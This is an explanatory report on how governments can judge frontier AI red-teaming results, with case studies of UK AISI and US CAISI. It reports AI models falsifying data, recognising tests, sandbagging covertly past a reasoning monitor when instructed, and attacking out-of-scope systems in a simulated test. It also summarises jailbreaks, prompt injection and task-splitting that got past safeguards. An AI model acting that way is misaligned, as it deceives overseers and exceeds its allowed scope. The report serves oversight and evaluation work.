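# Government capacity to evaluate red-teaming results from frontier AI developers

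## What red-teaming results contain and what it takes to judge them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before releasing one, its developer usually tests whether it could help cause serious harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into protected computer systems. The developer also tests the safeguards, which are the trained refusals and filters that should stop the model from giving such help. Some of this testing consists of evaluations, which are structured tests that usually produce a score. Some is red-teaming, in which people or automated attackers try to make the model do harm or to get past its safeguards, to find weaknesses. Developers publish many of the results in a report called a system card. Governments increasingly receive results too, under a law in some places and a voluntary agreement in others.

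A government that wants to rely on red-teaming results has to know whether they are sound. How hard that is depends on what the developer has shared and how thoroughly officials intend to check it.

### What a developer hands over

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model in September 2026, is a useful example. It covers everything a government would need to find in a submission: the threat tested, the model version, the safeguards in place, the attempts made, the effort put into the test, the scores and the conclusion.

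The threat determines what counts as a dangerous result. For biology, OpenAI uses two thresholds. A model is "High" if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It is "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. The company believes novices fail mainly because they lack hands-on laboratory skill, so it tests for the High threshold by asking models about troubleshooting experiments. An official who thought novices fail for another reason, such as trouble getting materials, would want different tests.

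A model name can cover several versions. Developers save snapshots, or checkpoints, during training, and they often make a "helpful-only" version that lacks the trained refusals, so that testers can see what the model can do. The public product adds further safeguards, including classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous content. OpenAI ran its main jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals, on the model without the product's other safeguards. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests for biological risks, received an ordinary pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards.

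The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate, because the rate means little without it. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attackers, tested Astra on 1,810 attacks that hid malicious instructions in material the model reads while working. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra training or repeated tries. OpenAI tried several methods but still describes its capability results as a "lower bound", because other prompts, longer runs or further training might reveal more ability.

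Astra's scores on the four High tests for biology follow, with thresholds that OpenAI based on the performance of human experts.

| Test | Threshold | Score | Score counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

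On the plain scores, Astra passes two of the four thresholds. OpenAI counts three because it treats every refusal as a correct answer to get a cautious upper figure. The third is the tacit-knowledge test, which has 60 questions. The plain score of 63.33% is 38 correct answers, and the score of 90% with refusals counted as correct is 54, so the model refused or sidestepped about 16 questions. Leaving those 16 out, as SecureBio does in its own scoring, gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the threshold. An official can do this arithmetic if the developer reports both scores.

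OpenAI concluded that Astra should count as High in biology and, from other tests, that it had reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI both set the thresholds and drew the conclusions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, contains results on the same virology test but uses a lower bar. That bar is the average expert's score of 22.1%, while OpenAI uses its estimate of the 80th-percentile expert's score. Both companies' models score above both bars, so the choice of bar doesn't affect the result here, but it could for a weaker model.

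Figures can also change after a government has received them. OpenAI revised a set of health scores nineteen days after publishing the card because it had misconfigured the test. The company keeps an internal report on its safeguards, with details that could help attackers, and publishes only a summary.

### Where judgement enters

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) explained why red-teaming is subjective, drawing on a December 2024 workshop with people from academia, government and industry. A company that organises an exercise starts by predicting how its model might affect the world, and that prediction shapes who joins the red team, which scenarios they try and what the developer does with the findings. Harms that nobody predicted may go untested. The testers may also lack the necessary expertise or poorly represent attackers or ordinary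 users. Workshop participants acknowledged that the field had no best practices to measure an exercise against.

For these reasons, CSET treats a red-teaming result as a snapshot of what can happen under specific conditions. Red-teamers can prove that a weakness exists but cannot prove that a model has none, although people often take "we red-teamed the model for safety" as such proof.

Anthropic's 2026 results show that expert ratings can differ widely even with a written scoring guide. Anthropic asked experts to rate, from 0 to 4, how much Mythos 5.1 would help someone develop a chemical or biological weapon. Two of the chemists judged it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it 0, the score for no useful information beyond textbooks and simple web searches. The difference could come from the scenarios, the experts' skill at prompting or their standards, and an official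 would need the transcripts to find out which.

Deciding whether an attack succeeded also takes judgement. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to help reproduce known software attacks, and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and reclassified all 11. In one case, the model had found and patched a flaw, which company policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into harmless-looking pieces, each of which the policy also allows. Six of those ten sessions produced no working attack, and the other four produced one only with help from a second, weaker model. Anthropic's reading is reasonable, since Fable 5.1 never saw the whole plan. But a real attacker can also split a task and use two models, so a government might prefer to count those four sessions as failures of the safeguards.

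### What 300 clean attempts prove

Suppose a developer reports 300 independent attempts to get a harmful answer, none of which succeeded. If the chance of a harmful answer is *p* on each attempt, the chance of 300 clean attempts is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. This value is about 3 divided by 300, or 1%, by a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. So the test gives good grounds for thinking that the model fails less than once in 100 attempts, but not for any stronger claim.

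Suppose the true success rate of an attack is 0.5% per attempt. The chance that 300 attempts find nothing is 0.995^300, or 22%. An attacker who makes 200 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.995^200, or 63%. To be 95% confident that such an attacker has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, the developer would need about 11,700 attempts with no successes.

Red teams reuse techniques, so real attempts are not independent, and 300 failed attempts are weaker evidence than they seem. If the team tried ten techniques thirty times each, and each technique either always works or never does, the team has in effect made ten observations. The 95% upper bound on the share of techniques that work is then 26% rather than 1%.

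Attackers also learn from earlier attempts. Anthropic tests its safeguards with an automated attacker that can call the model up to 400 times, receives a notice whenever the safeguards block it, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. Attackers share what they learn, too. Once somebody has found a universal jailbreak, which works across many different requests, the next person to use it may succeed almost every time. Dependence between attempts can also lower the chance of success. An unskilled attacker who repeats one failing request 200 times gains very little, so 63% is too high for that person.

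A competent reader would therefore ask how many different techniques the 300 attempts used, who or what produced them, and whether the attackers could adapt. The reader would also ask which version of the model was attacked, and with which safeguards on. Another question is how accurate the grading was, because a grader that misses half of all harmful answers doubles the upper bound to 2%. The 300 attempts may also have been only the last round, run after the developer had fixed the failures from earlier rounds. And the definition of failure may be narrow. OpenAI reports that four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met its severity criteria, which cover how much forbidden help an attack unlocks and how much of its ability the model keeps. A reader would still need to know how many attacks fell just short of those criteria.

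### How a result can look safer than it is

Weak elicitation can hide an ability altogether. In one test OpenAI had Astra attack a widely used web browser, with up to 64 subordinate agents working on the task and experts who supervised but gave no hints. The model needed 29 hours to produce its first working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. Testers who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. (The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. Astra broke the official release after 12 more hours.)

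Simple changes to the test setup can also affect results. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench, which counts how many of 16 steps towards a full software attack a model achieves, and it averaged 11.80. Adding a single prompt to keep trying, which the test software sent each time the model stopped early, raised the average modestly to 12.61.

Testing the wrong version can be more misleading. Fable 5.1 is the version for the general public, and when its safeguards flag a request as a cyber risk, most of Anthropic's interfaces send the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An official who measured hacking ability through the public product would mostly be measuring Opus 4.8. Anthropic tested the new model with safeguards off and found much greater hacking ability.

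The same model can produce different results depending on how it is deployed. In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time through the bare programming interface and 94% of the time in the consumer app, where Anthropic adds written safety instructions. A government that received only the app's figure would know little about products that other companies build on the interface. Results can also depend on which version of the model was tested. Anthropic's human red-teamers generally worked with an earlier snapshot, which Anthropic describes as representative of the final model. That may well be right, but an outsider would have to test both versions to confirm it.

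The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 50.6% of samples. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour gave no substantial evidence about the model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developer intended). Recognising a test could also make a model look worse than it is, if it breaks rules only when it believes that nothing is real.

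A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The monitor had caught nearly all of those by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. The experiment tested whether Astra could sandbag when instructed, and does not suggest that it does so unprompted. Still, the result weakens any argument that a low score proves a low ability, and a government that reads only the scores has no other evidence to support that argument.

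### Four levels of checking

Officials can check a submission at four levels, and each demands more than the one before.

| Level | Staff | Equipment | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | A few people who know machine learning and statistics, and a specialist for each threat | Secure storage | The full report, including parts that the public does not see |
| Questioning the developer | The same people, with experience of running such tests | Secure means of viewing transcripts | Transcripts, grading rules and the developer's engineers |
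| Rerunning its tests | Engineers who can build and repair test software | Computing power and isolated networks | The exact model version, with and without safeguards, plus test questions and grading code |
| Designing new tests | Researchers who understand both AI and the threat | More computing power and, for some biology, a laboratory | Longer access, a helpful-only version and the model's reasoning |

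A careful reader can catch a good deal. The arithmetic on refusals requires only the report. A reader can also see that OpenAI and Anthropic ran ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 software flaws, under different limits. OpenAI capped the amount of text the model could produce, while Anthropic capped the time at two or six hours and had the model under test judge whether its own attacks used the intended flaw. The two companies' scores are therefore not directly comparable. But reading this closely takes time. Anthropic's card is more than 200 pages long, and OpenAI published its own two days later.

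By questioning developers, officials can uncover problems that test scores don't show. OpenAI retired a protein-design test partly because some early model checkpoints had used a label in the test software, which contained the words "single_true", to infer how many correct answers to expect. The company found this by reading transcripts, which an official would have to know to request.

Reproducing a test result depends on small technical details. For one benchmark on finding software flaws, OpenAI judged the public grading program inadequate and added a second AI agent to check the results. A government that used the public program could get a different score for the same model. Several of OpenAI's newer biology tests rely on unpublished laboratory data, which a government would have to obtain from OpenAI or its partners. An exact rerun would also repeat any oversights in the developer's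 original test.

New tests can reveal behavior that the developer's own tests did not. In one of its tests, OpenAI planted two tempting but forbidden targets beside very hard hacking problems, and Astra attacked neither. OpenAI warned that this result was limited evidence of how Astra would behave in other settings. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, then built a different test from recent real incidents, with a simulated internet connection that seemed to have been left on by accident. In that test, Astra attacked simulated software projects outside its task in 60 of 499 runs. It still did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. UK AISI could not tell how much these results were due to the model's suspicion that the setting was simulated.

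Matching a developer's full effort would be expensive. One measured part of OpenAI's automated red-teaming used an estimated 200,000 hours on A100-class AI chips, equal to 1,000 such chips running for more than eight days, not counting the computing used by the attackers themselves. UK AISI's result shows that a government can find an important flaw without spending as much, but it needs people who can work out where to look.

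### Capacity, access and power

Technical capacity is the staff, expertise, computing equipment, secure facilities and time that a government itself has for judging results. Access is what the developer lets the government see and use, from documents to model versions. Legal power is the authority to demand information, delay a release or order a fix. A government can have one of these without the others, though people often conflate them. For example, an expert team may have the wrong version of the model, or a regulator may have the right to see everything but no staff who can interpret it.

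Astra's outside testers had limited access. Apollo could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 to compare how often the models mentioned being tested. OpenAI also reports that UK AISI had limited time and could not complete its tests of how easily a monitor could follow Astra's work on long tasks. In some of UK AISI's long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing, and having more staff would not have supplied them.

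Legal arrangements also vary. In the European Union, developers submit Model Reports to a regulator with broad powers. Chinese rules require a safety assessment before a service launches, and some governments may rely on private auditors for skills they lack.

Two proposals from 2024 addressed what governments should do with developers' reports. At the time, an executive order by President Biden required American developers to report red-teaming results for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

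In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that safety test results go to government bodies, independent experts and other developers that share their own results. Only governments would receive details of training and deployment. A government recipient would need the ability to keep secrets, the competence to analyse what it receives, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. They warned that building this combination would take significant time and talent. They also suggested sending different information to different agencies, such as cybersecurity findings to a cybersecurity agency. Specialists would then see the reports, but each agency would still need somebody who understands AI testing.

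*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) proposes a reporting system based on cybersecurity practice, where researchers who find a software flaw warn those who can fix it before telling the public. Anyone who found a dangerous ability in an AI model would report it to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defender" agencies, giving them time to prepare before the news became public. In one of the paper's scenarios, a developer finds a hacking ability before releasing a model, and the government and AI developers use that ability to protect critical infrastructure.

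The proposal deals mainly with routing reports to officials. O'Brien and colleagues identified an "evaluation gap", a lack of robust tests and of agreement on which abilities are dangerous, but they did not try to close it and assumed that evaluation methods would improve. They also warned that vague definitions could lead cautious companies to report too much and overwhelm the officials sorting the reports. To help the government judge the reports, they recommended that Congress fund the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, so that agencies could run evaluations themselves or audit companies' evaluations.

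## The United Kingdom: a well-staffed institute without regulatory powers

Britain has a government team, UK AISI, that runs its own evaluations of frontier models. This is much of what O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to fund. UK AISI designs new tests and runs them on unreleased models, which is the most demanding of the four levels of checking. However, it depends on developers to provide those models, and it cannot delay a release, whatever it finds.

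### From taskforce to institute

The institute grew out of a taskforce on frontier AI that Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. The same year, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalled in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, that the three told him AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them.

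In November 2023, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced the creation of the AI Safety Institute. The institute, which became the AI Security Institute in 2025, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

### People, money and computing

UK AISI reported in mid-2026 that it had more than 100 technical staff, plus teams for policy, operations and strategy. (The New York Times put the total staff at roughly 100 in May, which looks too low given the official figure.) The institute's budget was £66 million a year. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a summer 2026 article in Transformer, put this at almost six times the funding of CAISI, the American testing centre, which had less than a third as many staff.

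The October 2026 Budget included an additional £120 million for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is almost two years' funding at the earlier rate. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, gave a figure of £500 million from the same Budget, but that sum also covers cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

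Pay is the obvious difficulty in recruitment. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. The institute competes by offering influence and interesting work. *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, an AISI job advert from August 2026, mentions the institute's direct lines to the Prime Minister's office and its work with frontier developers. Some employees described the job to The New York Times as a government "tour of duty".

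This has attracted people who have worked at the companies. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Between them, Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Other staff came from universities and the intelligence agencies. Xander Davies, who leads a red team and was 25 in May 2026, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

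Staff leave when their tours of duty end, though, so the institute must keep replacing people whose main value is their knowledge of current models. Staff who hope to return to an AI company also have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Hogarth, now the institute's chair, sold an early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, which is some evidence that these ties have not softened its findings.

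The institute has priority access to national research computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. That figure is the value of the whole programme, so it is a poor guide to how many chips the institute can use in a given week, but it suggests that computing is a smaller obstacle for UK AISI than for most governments. The institute could conceivably run an automated red-teaming effort the size of OpenAI's, which used 200,000 chip-hours.

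### How a test works

Between May and August 2025, for example, UK AISI worked with OpenAI to test the safeguards on GPT-5 and on ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The tests checked whether the safeguards prevented people from using the models to make biological weapons. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* describes the arrangements, based on what the companies disclosed.

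OpenAI took part voluntarily, since the institute had no power to demand access. It then provided five things:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not made public
- versions of the models without guardrails
- internal guidance on its safety policies
- access to the models that it uses to monitor safety
- custom tools for the testing

Testers can learn from the policy guidance which answers the company counts as failures. This might prevent a dispute like the one over Trajectory Labs' 11 possible breaks. With access to the monitoring models, testers can look for attacks that the monitors miss instead of guessing why an attempt failed.

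The institute then runs its own attacks. New York Times reporters watched one session in May 2026, against a chatbot that the newspaper agreed not to name. Four experts asked it directly for help with a biological weapon, and it refused. They then used their own software to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave detailed instructions.

When the team finds a problem, it shares its results with the company. Davies said companies then try to fix the weakness and report back. The company gets free expert testing, and the institute learns how the safeguards work and how the company responds to reported weaknesses.

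The public learns much less. Developers mention some of the findings in system cards and blog posts. The institute publishes some research but keeps much of its work private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies. It has good reason to be careful, but outsiders cannot tell how many weaknesses it reported, how serious they were or whether developers fixed them all.

### What the testers found that developers had missed

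Some of the best evidence of the institute's skill comes from the developers' own documents. Transformer reported that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. A company has little reason to credit a government with finding flaws in its product unless the flaws are real, but the lists are not a full record because the developer decides what goes into its card.

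The institute can also work quickly. In the spring of 2026, Davies's team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice.

Anthropic says it gave British and American officials deeper access by letting them test Claude at several stages of development and giving them its classifier system so that they could look for jailbreaks. The officials found several ways to get past Claude's protections with prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attack that Gray Swan used on Astra. They also found a new kind of universal jailbreak that standard detection missed. Anthropic judged it so severe that it restructured its safeguard architecture instead of fixing only that vulnerability.

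CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had concluded deeper access could help government red-teamers find more sophisticated weaknesses. Anthropic also valued the testers' knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threats, which governments have in unusual depth. This is a company's account of its own programme, and nobody tested equally skilled people with less access for comparison. But rebuilding a safeguard system is expensive, so Anthropic's decision to do it is better evidence of the testing's value than its praise. The claim about access is also plausible, since testers who can examine a classifier directly can find its blind spots faster than those who see only the final refusals.

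Accounts differ on how far this access goes. CyberScoop reported that the two companies' cooperation with the British and American governments included training data. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train their top models. UK AISI claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Because every arrangement is voluntary, access may vary by company and project.

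### The December 2026 network test

The institute tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a skilled human about 20 hours. The institute then built harder ranges, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains.

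Zero Energy is the hardest of them so far. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate areas for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include single sign-on, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and security software on individual machines (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The US security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, helped review the design.

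Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path that the builders had put there for models to find. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and their goal was to gain administrative control of the research area without being told how.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
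| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

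Twelve successes in twelve runs are fairly strong evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra's performance on Zero Energy. If the runs were independent, the 95% lower bound on its success rate there is 78%, because a model with a lower rate would succeed in all twelve runs less than 5% of the time. But because every run attacked the same network, the result is only a single observation of how the model performs against well-defended networks in general.

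At the median price, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 in model usage, but designing, building and securing the range took five months. For a government doing this kind of testing, the main expense is the people who can build a realistic target.

The institute was open about the test's limits. It had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do. OpenAI reported that, in its own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The range had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. One set of Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. Unlike most organisations' networks, the simulated one was small and had no cloud services or real users.

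A mistake in the router's configuration also helped the models by letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines at the network's edge. The test therefore showed what they could do after that first stage, but not whether they could have completed it.

Other limits may have led the tests to understate the risk. The institute noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' performance. It also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

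### Checking OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra, like GPT-6 Astra, as Critical in cybersecurity. A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or devise and carry out a new attack strategy against a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

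Zero Energy is close to a direct test of the second. The target was hardened, and the models received only an objective. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team built the range to find out whether models could discover and exploit an attack path by themselves. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating. They don't settle the matter, because the setup error weakens the claim that the models attacked a hardened target from start to finish, and nobody was defending the network.

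*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier outside evaluation by the security company Irregular, reached a more cautious conclusion. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two evaluators used different targets and may have meant different things by "hardened". Time limits can also change such a result. If the institute had stopped GPT-6 Astra after 24 hours, at least half of its successful runs would have counted as failures. An official who saw only one of these evaluations could have misjudged the model.

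The institute could make this check because it had its own range, its own staff and a version of the model without cyber safeguards. But the case was politically easy, because the institute agreed with a company that had already given its model the most serious rating. The British system would face a much harder test if a developer rated its model as safe despite the institute's evidence to the contrary.

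### Does Britain show that the problem is solvable?

Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney told The New York Times that the institute had become a template for other governments, and Australia opened its own centre in 2026. Britain's success in hiring partly supports using it as a model. In about three years, Britain hired more than 100 technical staff on government pay, and they found weaknesses that some of the world's richest technology companies had missed. A shortage of talent therefore does not fully excuse a wealthy country for lacking such an institute, although a hundred governments could not all recruit from the same small group of experts.

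Other countries would find the institute's access to models harder to copy. When Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States that received it for safety testing. Anthropic chose to share it, and another country with equally good testers would have had no right to the model. A developer preparing a release is also unlikely to let dozens of governments test its model, which is one reason some governments test jointly.

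British access also depends on the US government, which put export controls on Mythos and Fable in 2026. In October, the Cabinet Office (2026) announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The wording suggests that the companies' consent may no longer be enough for access.

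Developers also control how long testing lasts. The institute had access to GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about a week before OpenAI launched it. Twelve runs at a median of 15.4 hours would take more than seven days if run one after another, so the institute must have run many of them at once, which it could do because the range was ready. Four days would have been far too short to design a new test in response to something unexpected. The institute had already run out of time in its earlier work on GPT-6 Astra.

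Short testing windows make preparation more important, but the tests the institute prepares become outdated quickly. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, said that it had expected the Zero Energy range to remain difficult for much longer. A range that a model solves every time can't show whether the next model is more capable, so the institute now needs a harder one. If that also takes five months to build, OpenAI may release several models before it is ready.

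One advantage of voluntary access is that companies may share more with researchers who cannot punish them than with a regulator whose findings could lead to a fine. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes and unguarded models, which is well beyond what a company would normally choose to show an enforcer. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. If it became a regulator, it could demand models but might lose some of the companies' openness, which makes its tests so good. Britain could try to get both benefits by giving the powers to a separate body that relies on the institute's advice.

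For now, the institute's strength is its influence inside government. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security advisor to the government's AI Taskforce. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. O'Brien and colleagues had proposed much the same route, which works without any power over the developer.

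The institute also has the Prime Minister's attention. On 30 November 2026 it published its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which Burnham quoted to a parliamentary committee the same day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda during Britain's 2027 presidency.

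Yet he could only ask the companies to be transparent and offer them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had been blunter in October, telling developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, but this too was advice. The government is considering new rules on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses through the system that its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would set up. Officials would learn more from such reports about what had already gone wrong, but the institute would still be unable to stop a developer from releasing a model that had failed its tests.

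## The United States: testing expertise with little authority

UK AISI relies on the goodwill of companies that are mostly American. The US government has legal powers over those companies that Britain lacks, and for almost fifteen months it had an order in force that required them to report red-teaming results. It also employs some highly regarded testers, but the officials who can judge test results have had little say in how the government responds.

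### The duty to report, 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023, relying on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. The definition covered models with safeguards, so a company could not avoid reporting by training its model to refuse dangerous requests.

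The threshold of 10^26 computing operations applied only until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

Companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected the training process and the finished model. They also had to report how the model performed in red-team tests and what they had done to improve the results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency inside the Commerce Department, had the job of writing guidance for those tests. Until it did so, companies had to report any red-teaming they had done on four dangers:

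- making it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- finding software vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- copying or spreading itself

The reporting section did not require companies to run such tests, so a company that had run none would have had nothing to report.

The order's reporting section also named no office to study the results, which companies had to send to "the Federal Government" on the Commerce Secretary's instructions. It set no deadline for a response and gave nobody the power to delay a release. The necessary expertise was spread across departments. NIST was responsible for the red-teaming guidance, while the Department of Energy, which runs national laboratories, had 270 days to start developing tools that could test models for nuclear, biological and chemical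 dangers. A Commerce official with a company's biology results might have needed help from both to interpret them.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, ending the duty to report, but the voluntary arrangements remained. In 2024 NIST had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. Such access is more useful than a report for judging a model, but companies choose whether to grant it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that these agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for telling the public about the testing.

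### CAISI's staff, money and agreements

CAISI does this testing for NIST. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute. Its newest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, includes "Super Intelligence," President Trump's preferred term for AI.

Transformer's comparison with UK AISI implies that CAISI has a few dozen staff. They include Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, who formerly led OpenAI's alignment work. According to Transformer, CAISI has a reputation for having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

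CAISI has about $15 million for 2026. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which mainly pays for updating federal computer systems. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, put the budget at $10 million, or about an eighth of UK AISI's, apparently because it left out the loan. The lower figure better reflects what CAISI can count on. If CAISI uses the loan to hire permanent staff, it will soon need another way to pay them.

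According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI's duties include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It must also assess foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This last duty fits poorly with testing, because an agency that defends American AI abroad has a reason to play down bad news about American models.

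CAISI's access grew in May 2026, when the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The companies would hand over new models before release so that government scientists could look for security flaws. Later that month the department deleted the announcement from its website, for reasons that were unclear, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. But Transformer's sources said in the summer that CAISI was still testing frontier models.

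### How CAISI lost influence in 2026

In April the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. The White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of its hostility towards Anthropic, according to Transformer. His replacement, Chris Fall, was a senior adviser in the Commerce Department who had earlier run the Department of Energy's Office of Science (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Fall knew how to manage government science, but CAISI lost a director who had worked at one of the companies whose models it tests.

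At around the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI: Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported this, citing the news website The Information.

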